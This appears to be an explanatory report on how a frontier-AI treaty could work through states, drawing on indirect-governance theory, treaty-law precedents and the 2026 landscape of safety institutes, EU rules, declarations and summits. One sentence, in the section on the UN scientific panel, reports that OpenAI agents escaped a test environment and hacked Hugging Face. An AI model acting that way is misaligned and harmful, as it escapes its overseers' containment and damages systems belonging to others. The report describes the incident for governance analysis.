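# International bodies for frontier AI that act through states

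## What does it mean for an international AI body to act through states?

An international body that acts through states sets rules for governments and leaves the governments to regulate companies. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, writes safety standards for air travel but leaves its member states to license pilots and ground aircraft under their own laws. As of late 2026, no comparable treaty exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a treaty would require states to regulate developers, which train the models, and compute providers, which own or rent out the chips and data centres used to train and run them.

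Political scientists call the arrangement indirect governance. A rule-maker works through an intermediary to change the conduct of others. Here the intermediary is a state together with its national authority, the regulator or institute that carries out the state's treaty duties. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) observe in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* that most governance is indirect, as when professional associations help run safety regulation or private auditors check certification schemes. The international case is unusual because the intermediary is a sovereign state, usually far more powerful than the body meant to direct it.

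### One rule, followed down the chain

Suppose a treaty requires every model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to pass a set of safety tests before release. Such a figure is called a compute threshold. Suppose also that a developer finishes training a model above the threshold in a country that has ratified the treaty.

The developer is not a party to the treaty and has no obligations under it, because treaties are agreements among states. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must perform in good faith the treaties they have joined, and they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state consents. At the top level, then, the obligations are between governments, each of which has promised the others roughly that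 models above the threshold and within its jurisdiction will go through the tests.

The same governments create the international body and give it tasks. It decides which tests count, how to measure training computation, when to move the threshold and how to check on members. It must keep to its mandate, and members must provide whatever the treaty lists, such as reports, dues and perhaps access for reviewers. The body can tell a state that its testing system falls short of the standard, but it cannot fine the developer or order it to hold back the model, because nobody has given the body that power.

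The state holds the power to bind developers. Its legislature passes a statute that makes testing a condition of release, names a national authority and sets penalties. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law automatically, while in others, including the United Kingdom, it has no effect inside the country until parliament legislates. This difference matters less for a testing rule, because a treaty is unlikely to name the office that receives the test results or set the size of the fine, so both kinds of country still have to enact those details.

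The developer acquires a duty only at this point, and it owes that duty to its own state under that state's law. It runs the tests and files the results. The authority accepts them, asks for more or blocks the release, and the developer can challenge the decision in a domestic court. The authority answers to its minister, its legislature and those same courts. It normally owes the international body nothing in its own right, and when it sends a report abroad it does so on the state's behalf. If the developer rented its chips in a second country, that country is also a host state (a state whose law governs a developer or data centre) with its own treaty duty, so two chains of legal duties apply to the same model.

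If the developer releases the model untested, it breaks domestic law and the authority can punish it. Whether the state has broken the treaty is a separate question, which depends on how a few words of the treaty are drafted.

### A duty of result or a duty of care

The treaty might impose a duty of result, such as "Each party guarantees that no untested model above the threshold is released from its territory." A state breaches this duty if such a model is released, however hard its government tried to prevent it. The treaty might instead impose what lawyers call a duty of conduct, or due diligence, such as "Each party shall take all appropriate measures to ensure that developers test their models." A state breaches this duty by failing to make a reasonable effort, so a state that made the effort has complied even if an untested model is released.

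Deep-sea mining is the closest legal precedent. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the convention calls the Area, if a state sponsors it. Article 139(1), reproduced in *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), gives states "the responsibility to ensure" that companies of their nationality, or under their effective control, follow the convention's rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), treats this responsibility as an obligation of due diligence rather than a guarantee, and separately sets out direct obligations that the state must meet itself. The chamber held rich and poor sponsoring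 states to the same standard. It also held that the standard can rise as knowledge improves or as the activity becomes riskier, which would matter a good deal for frontier AI, where a test suite can go out of date within a year.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about climate change in July 2025. In a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the court says a state fails to exercise diligence if, for example, it does not pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions by private actors. The state is then responsible for failing to regulate, rather than for the company's emissions. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* adds that the court read the duty to take domestic measures under Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement as covering private activities too. *ICJ advisory opinion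 on states' climate-related obligations*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the court endorsed an ITLOS opinion under which due diligence is most relevant where private persons or entities carry out most of the activity. Frontier AI closely fits that description. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, and these concern other treaties, but they suggest how an international court would probably read an AI treaty that told states to "ensure" something.

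A duty of result is easier to judge than a duty of due diligence, since somebody either tested the model or did not. But a government could then breach the treaty through a concealed training run that it had no realistic way of finding, and few governments would sign on those terms. They would sign a due diligence duty more readily, though it is harder to apply because someone has to decide how much effort was enough. The seabed opinion suggests a sensible way to combine the two. The treaty can require results where the government itself is in control, such as having a statute in force by a certain date, giving an authority the legal power to stop a release, and reporting every model that crosses the threshold. For the developer's own conduct, it can require due diligence from the government.

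### Delegation, orchestration and the state in the middle

A legal duty is different from influence over the intermediary. Abbott, Genschel and their co-authors Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl distinguish two kinds of influence. In delegation, a principal gives an agent a conditional grant of authority, pays it, monitors it and can take the authority back, as when a government hires a private military contractor. In orchestration, the rule-maker finds a third party that already shares its aims and enlists its voluntary help with money, guidance or public endorsement. An orchestrator can nudge its intermediary and make its support conditional, but it cannot give the intermediary orders.

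The book chapter *Orchestration* (2015) places both in a larger scheme based on whether the rule-maker has hard control or only soft influence, and whether it deals with its targets directly.

| | Hard control | Soft influence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hierarchy: the rule-maker commands the target | Collaboration: the rule-maker works with the target |
| Indirect | Delegation: an agent under control | Orchestration: a willing intermediary |

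The chapter argues that international organisations often end up in the bottom right-hand corner because they have ambitious goals, restrictive mandates, small budgets and member states that watch them closely. Much early thinking about AI institutions belongs there too. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) describes a "coordinator" that would help like-minded countries align their ethical guidelines, certification schemes and testing procedures, and notes that other scholars call this role an orchestrator. Stix lists the drawbacks one would expect of a body that cannot give orders. It amplifies only the interests its members already share, and the best-resourced efforts tend to dominate the common position.

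Orchestration is defined by consent at each step, which a treaty containing the hypothetical testing rule would not require. Once a state has ratified the treaty, it cannot skip a year's tests because its priorities have changed. The body also doesn't need to find governments that share its enthusiasm, because the duty binds reluctant members too. The arrangement therefore belongs with delegation on the hard side of the table.

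This is an unusual kind of delegation, though. In the standard theory, a principal must be able to grant authority and rescind it. An international body does not give a state its authority over companies. The state had its legislature and police before the body existed and will keep them if the body finds it in breach. The member states also founded the body, finance it and supervise it, so they are its principals as well as its intermediaries. The arrangement's binding force comes entirely from the legal obligation and whatever reviews and penalties the treaty attaches to it. Abbott and colleagues describe what happens when these are missing. A weak government may still present an arrangement as a contract with an agent, but in practice the arrangement resembles orchestration because the government cannot enforce the contract. An AI treaty with strict wording but no means of checking compliance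 would also come to resemble orchestration.

### Three parties, or more

Principal-agent theory focuses on a principal's control over its agent. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) focuses on a third party in regulation, which scholars typically describe as a relationship between a regulator and a target. In the paper's regulator-intermediary-target model, the regulator makes the rule, the target has to follow it, and the intermediary supplies expertise and feedback, helps with implementation, monitors the target and builds trust. Under the testing rule, the international body is the regulator, the state with its national authority is the intermediary, and the developer is the target.

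Intermediaries in this model do more than relay commands. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal write in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* that they may assist the regulator, the target or both, and that they draw on their own capabilities, authority and legitimacy. A national AI authority would explain the international body's tests to developers, hear their complaints that a test measures the wrong thing, and pass the sensible complaints back to the body. The body needs this exchange because its own staff will rarely watch an AI model in training. But the same close contact lets developers win the authority over to their view of the rules, which scholars of regulation call capture.

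Real systems often have more than three parties. *Understanding complex governance relationships in food safety regulation* (2017) breaks European and private food-safety regimes down into "regulatory chains", in which each actor contributes to and affects the process. An AI chain could also gain more parties. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators, audit them against government-set outcomes, and require companies to buy their services. They argue that there is a technical deficit because legislatures and public regulators struggle to translate legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Under a treaty, a private regulator would stand between the national authority and the developer. The state might gain engineering skill it could not hire, but the international body would have to judge how well a government supervises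 a private company that supervises a developer.

### The governor's dilemma

Because every intermediary has its own goals, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* how intermediaries are selected and by whom. Selection involves a trade-off between ability and loyalty, which already appears in the 2015 article on delegation and orchestration. A principal picks its agent for ability and relies on contracts and monitoring to keep it loyal. The typical failure is an agent that is capable but unwilling. For example, from the 1980s many municipalities contracted out their water supply under contracts that specified prices, quality and maintenance. Many suppliers still persistently underinvested in maintenance, and many municipalities took the service back in the 1990s and 2000s.

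An orchestrator chooses intermediaries that share its goals, and it typically fails by choosing one that is willing but incapable. When foreign donors wanted ethnic reconciliation in post-war Kosovo, their most willing partners were multi-ethnic, multilingual local organisations. These groups had little political effect because all sides despised them for staying neutral. The donors could have made them more popular only by urging them to join the conflict.

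The four scholars later named this trade-off the "governor's dilemma", the title of their 2020 book. A competent intermediary is hard to control because its competence makes it independent, while a controllable one is often incompetent. Strengthening a weak intermediary does not reliably solve the problem. For example, after 1992 European Union governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. The banks came to depend less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many of the largest lobbied against those governments to move banking oversight from the national to the European level.

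Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, explains why the loss of control tends to get worse with time. A regulator depends on an intermediary to the extent that it needs the intermediary's resources to meet its goals and can't easily replace them. Kruck studies credit rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Financial regulators in the United States and elsewhere wrote these grades into their rules, let their own capacity to assess risk lag behind, and then tried to reduce the agencies' role after the financial crisis. They largely failed because few substitutes existed and investors kept using the grades. Kruck argues that more power shifts to the intermediary when it starts out with more power, when the regulator hands over more authority, and when the arrangement lasts longer.

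Kruck writes about private firms, so the argument needs some care when applied to states. An international AI body looks to be in a worse position. A city can cancel a water contract, and a financial regulator can at least consider using another agency. An AI body must work through a state with jurisdiction over the developer, and for a company in San Francisco that is only the United States, unless the company moves. Advice to choose intermediaries well is therefore of little use, because the industry's location determines which states the body needs. States with leading developers can hire and train people who understand the models, but they have the least need to defer to an international secretariat. States without such developers may comply readily but have little to supervise.

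### Inspectors, or a shared laboratory

One response is for an international body to regulate companies directly. It could employ inspectors with the legal power to enter a developer's offices, run tests themselves and order changes. The seabed regime partly works this way. Article 153(4) of the Law of the Sea Convention requires the International Seabed Authority to exercise its own control over mining activities, alongside the duties of the sponsoring states. But the seabed it governs belongs to no state, so no government gives up jurisdiction over its own territory. AI developers and data centres are on national territory, where an inspector can enter a building, copy files or collect a fine only if local law allows it and local courts will enforce it. The European Union, whose Commission directly supervises the providers of general-purpose models, was able to arrange this among states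 that already shared a legislature and a high court.

The obstacles are greater between rival states. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list audits, certifications and licences as tasks an international organisation might one day perform, but they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. They see some hope because major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Even so, direct inspection would still depend on states, which would have to agree to it, legislate for it and continue to tolerate it.

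The other alternative is a laboratory that states own jointly, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics centre. If the most advanced models came only from there, the laboratory would manage safety testing internally. Ho and colleagues consider two milder versions. One is a partnership of governments and companies that develops frontier systems or widens access to them. The other is a research project that brings leading safety researchers together. They argue that the partnership would need a great deal of money to stay at the frontier, and would find it hard to widely distribute a technology with dangerous uses. They also argue that the safety project might struggle to get access to companies' models, and might draw researchers away from the laboratories that make them.

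Another difficulty is that a shared laboratory doesn't regulate anyone outside it. To replace regulation it would need a monopoly, so every participating state would have to ban private training above some threshold and enforce the ban against its own companies. The treaty would again depend on states to regulate developers, with a stricter rule than before.

### What the detour through states buys, and what it costs

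The strongest reason for going through states is that they have the power to coerce. A national authority can call on courts, police, licensing offices and customs officers, and an international secretariat has none of these. States also know their own corporate law, can summon an executive at short notice and, where the industry is large, can recruit people who have worked in it. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* lists access to targets and specialised knowledge among the standard benefits of working through a third party.

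Secrecy matters more for AI than for most regulated goods. Test results may describe how a model helps with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and the test set-up may expose trade secrets. A developer might show such material to officials with security clearance in its own country but refuse to send it to an organisation staffed partly by citizens of rival states. By working through national authorities, the body can learn that a test took place, which standard the authority applied and whether the model passed, without holding the dangerous details. Governments can also choose how to meet the same international standard, with one using a licensing law and another an existing product-safety agency. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to ratify.

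When states can decide how to apply shared rules, their practice can diverge. *Why regulators assess risk differently* (2020) compares food inspection in England, France, Germany and the Netherlands, which were all then subject to common EU rules for a closely integrated food industry. It reports that the four used starkly different models for judging where violations were likely and where to send inspectors. These neighbouring countries had long experience of shared regulation, and the hazards in food are well known. An AI treaty would join states with less in common and involve tests that experts still dispute, so practice would probably diverge at least as much.

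Acting through states is also slow. Governments have to agree on a standard, legislatures have to adopt it and authorities have to write procedures for it, each on its own schedule, while developers continue training models. Hadfield and Clark call the general lag between innovation and governance the pacing problem. They think delay is only part of the difficulty, because ordinary legal rules are poorly suited to controlling systems whose behaviour their designers cannot fully predict. A treaty adds at least one more layer of agreement to a domestic process that is already too slow.

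A body that hears about developers only from governments will also hear late, or not at all, when the news embarrasses a government. The World Health Organization faced this problem when some member states wanted to remain the only source of reports on their disease outbreaks. Abbott and colleagues recount that the organisation used the spread of the internet to orchestrate new networks that circulated outbreak information without waiting for those states. The networks proved useful during the SARS epidemic, and states approved them afterwards. The episode counts against relying on official channels alone, and it shows that a body can act through states for enforcement and still get some of its information elsewhere.

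Divided loyalty is probably the hardest of these problems, because better procedures do not remove it. The officials who test a developer's model serve a government that may also want that developer to beat its foreign competitors. Ho and colleagues note that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states less willing to regulate it adequately, and that opponents of regulation already cite national competitiveness. Such a government can pass the statute and open the office that the treaty requires, but give the office too few engineers to find problems.

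## Which parts of such a system already exist?

Governments have already built much of the part of the system that supervises developers. By December 2026, several countries had institutes that test frontier models, the European Union had a supervisor that could fine developers, and dozens of leaders had signed calls for common standards. No treaty connects these parts, so a government that supervises its developers badly breaks no international obligation written for frontier AI, and no international body is responsible for checking how well it supervises them.

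| Function | Who performs it now | Legal force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Standards organisations; the European Commission, through a code of practice; national institutes, through guidance | Mostly voluntary, though developers can use the EU code to show that they comply with EU law | A body with a mandate to set safety requirements for frontier models across borders |
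| Testing models | National institutes and the European Commission | The developer's consent, except that the Commission has a legal right of access | A right of access in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a duty to accept another country's results |
| Supervising companies | The European Commission, Chinese regulators, some US states | Binding within each jurisdiction | A US federal law, and consistent rules for models that developers use only internally |
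| Reviewing states | Parties to a Council of Europe convention, through reports to one another | Binding on states that have ratified it | Any review of how a state supervises frontier developers |
| Convening governments | The UN, the G7, a series of AI summits | Political, apart from the powers of the UN Security Council | Agreed thresholds that would trigger a meeting |

Existing standards mostly describe how a company should organise itself. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets out a management system for organisations that build or use AI. A company can be certified under it without showing that any particular model is safe. There is no international agreement on which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, or how strictly it must isolate a model during the tests. In October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including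 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing models with advanced cyber abilities, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026).

### Institutes that test by invitation

The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's technology department and has tested leading models before release under agreements with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a launch or fine anyone.

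The institute's access also depends on the goodwill of another government. In 2026 Washington asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from the institute. Anthropic then stopped UK officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and Washington reversed course after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The details rest largely on one newspaper's reporting, because news of the reversal came from the Telegraph on 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). If the reporting is right, a request from the developers' home government was enough to stop a test, and the United Kingdom had no legal right to invoke in reply.

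The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It also tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had followed by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

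Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a second route, described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). A developer may offer a model for evaluation, and officials measure its cyber abilities in a classified benchmarking process, which also sets the threshold for closer attention. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and mandatory rules would have to come from Congress. The order includes a clause, quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

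The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence, controls the designation, the central decision under this order, rather than CAISI. CAISI's parent agency has a consulting role in designing the framework, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. This arrangement is partly reasonable because the tests concern hacking and the results are sensitive. But other countries cannot easily adopt or check a threshold they are not allowed to see. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions and asks for verifiable evidence instead. That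 objection would be stronger for a foreign government than for an American one.

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The institute publishes guides to evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A separate 2025 law lets the government look into harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no penalties for developers that ignore the advice.

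A treaty could use all three institutes as testers almost immediately. None of them can block a release, however, so each country would have to strengthen its institute or pair it with a regulator to carry out the hypothetical testing rule. OpenAI has asked for a national law that makes testing by CAISI mandatory. The Decoder attributes this position partly to safety concerns and partly to commercial interest, since compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies.

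### Joint tests

The institutes already work together in a network that launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

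Its joint tests are mostly meant to find out whether different laboratories can measure the same thing. In a 2024 pilot, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested two openly available models with harmful prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The third, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led work on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated more on methodological problems, such as how a test's settings affect its results, than on ranking the models.

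Any international standard would depend on different laboratories getting consistent results. If two competent laboratories run the same test on the same model and get different answers, neither government has much reason to accept the other's approval. Results can also vary by language. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models performed markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, Berliner Zeitung reported in November 2026 ("Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit"). A model that passes its safety tests in English could therefore need further tests before Kenya or Barbados can rely on the result.

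The network is not based on a treaty. It cannot require members to run tests, and members that do run them have no duty to act on the results. Among forms of indirect governance, it is closest to orchestration, because the institutes voluntarily share methods and lend one another credibility.

### Where the law binds developers

China has binding rules, though they cover services offered to the public more than the training of models. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns what the model will say, including about politics. Officials can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures do not apply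 to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a dangerous model and run it internally without carrying out the assessment or filing its algorithm.

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from individual states. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office, but does not require government testing before release. California cannot join a treaty, because the US Constitution reserves that power to the federal government. The White House has issued orders intended to halt state regulation of AI, according to National Law Review.

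The European Union has gone furthest toward such a system. Under its AI Act of 2024, national authorities oversee most AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications or help doctors read scans. But the Commission, through its AI Office, has the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers use to build many other products.

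The strictest of those rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can request documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

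The Act's preamble justifies giving the Commission these powers as the best use of expertise gathered at Union level. The practical reasons are easy to infer. Only a few companies make such models, and the same model goes on sale in all 27 member states at once. If every state supervised it, 27 authorities would compete for the same scarce engineers, and the developer would face 27 investigations into the same facts. If only the state hosting the developer's European office supervised it, the other 26 would depend on that one authority's competence and independence.

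Ordinary AI systems are different because there are thousands of them, and a hospital or employer uses each in a particular setting. The member states already have authorities that know medical devices, machinery or banking. Someone has to visit the hospital, and a local official who speaks the language is better placed to do it than the Commission.

The two levels still have to cooperate, because many systems contain a general-purpose model. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the Act gives the AI Office powers over the system too.

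The EU's twenty-seven member states have long experience of acting through national authorities, yet they decided that this method was a poor fit for frontier models, which is evidence against an international body using it. But a new global body would lack the shared legal order that let them centralise supervision. There is also little evidence of how well the EU's central supervisor works, since its enforcement powers are a few months old. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report, though one would expect that view from the official responsible for enforcing it.

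### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI exists, a framework convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe helped negotiate the convention, and its signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. A state takes on the treaty's full duties only by ratifying it, and the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

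Parties must keep measures in place to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must give people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected a way to complain, and name at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

Parties must apply the convention's duties to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other private activity, a party has to "address" the risks, either by applying the same duties to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it announces its choice in a formal declaration. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national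 defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A party to this convention could host a developer training a model above 10^26 FLOP and comply without ever requiring a safety test before release. Training would often count as research, the state can choose softer measures for private companies, and the defence exclusion applies if the military is the customer. The negotiators were writing a human rights treaty for a wide range of AI uses, so this gap is not a drafting mistake, but it means that ratification is little evidence of how a country treats frontier developers.

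The convention's follow-up mechanism is the closest thing AI has to a system for reviewing what states do. A Conference of the Parties meets to discuss how the convention is working. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and at intervals afterwards, on what it has done about both public and private activities. The conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably. It cannot impose penalties, and because it has no inspectors, it relies largely on governments' own accounts of their performance.

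### What leaders signed in late 2026

On 21 September, Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a one-page appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 first-day signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

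The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but do not say who should require it. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal itself creates no agency, threshold or testing regime. A government could sign it and do no more than explore the idea without breaking its word.

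The Paris text is more specific. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as signatories on 9 November. The numbers grew here too. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers shortly before 23 November, and on that day President Macron of France spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to the dpa-AFX report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

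The signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. This passage matters most for a system built on states because national authorities would hold developers to the common aim, much as they would under a treaty. The word "recognized" is also useful because it would let a small country rely on standards written by a better-equipped authority.

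However, the promise is only as strong as the standards it refers to. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the US federal framework is voluntary. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* covered the launch. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed on the first day, but the European Commission, which is the competent authority for general-purpose models under the AI Act, does not appear on the list of 9 November.

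Some of the companies' other promises are concrete. They commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The Chinese measures and the Council of Europe convention largely leave out training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, and they see a role for the International Network in making results comparable.

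Other promises are less strict. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with existing practices, and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a company has built its shutdown mechanism. It is still more demanding than the White House accord of September 2026, because it gives national authorities a role. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed that accord, which also has no formal enforcement.

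Two weeks later the UN and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The hosts closed it with the Bridgetown Call to Action, a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung reported that it was still unclear who would formally join. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the call urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Gill explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres wanted national approaches to share terms and produce comparable assessments without following a single model, according to WAM's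 *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

This adds little to anyone's obligations, but it does address a weakness of any treaty that relies on national authorities, since many countries hardly have one. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion. The Bridgetown text names no donors, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

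### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and other forums

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI outside the military field. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An international body would need that kind of analysis to decide which tests to require. But the panel cannot compel a developer to hand over evidence, and UN Secretary-General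 António Guterres had to invite experts from the laboratories and institutes to engage with it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other participants, open to every UN member. According to Guterres in Berliner Zeitung, 111 of the countries at its first session, in July 2026, were joining an AI debate for the first time. This breadth matters if a treaty is to reach beyond the countries that already have institutes. The Dialogue can discuss standards but cannot adopt binding ones.

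Smaller forums have struggled to sustain work on a subject from year to year. The G7's Hiroshima process, begun in 2023, invites developers to publish reports on how they manage risk. The organisers updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Evian summit in June did not mention the process, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* observes. The AI summit series that began in Britain in 2023 met in New Delhi in February 2026, where the United States signed the declaration. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) reported that analysts had predicted the meeting's broad agenda would make strong pledges unlikely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Dawn (2026). The next summit is due in Geneva in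 2027, and the British government plans to use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to LBC.

The UN Security Council is the only one of these forums that can impose obligations on states that have not agreed to them. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Council can order measures when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. One of the five, the United States, told the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

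## What designs have been proposed for frontier AI?

Researchers began designing the missing treaty in 2023, three years before the Paris declaration. Most of their proposals leave the regulation of companies to governments, but they differ over what an international body should do. It could assess a country's whole regulatory system, decide which countries may import advanced chips, judge individual models or supervise training.

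Ho and colleagues proposed an early set of institutions in 2023. Besides the development partnership and the joint safety project, they suggested a commission to build expert agreement about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and a governance organisation to set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The UN's new scientific panel does roughly what they proposed for the commission. They described the governance organisation only in outline, but later proposals explain how it could work and what would happen to a country that neglected its duties.

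### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. It would examine a country's laws and its capacity to enforce them, then decide whether the country meets the international standard. This approach, known as jurisdictional certification, is modeled on those used in aviation, shipping and by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering.

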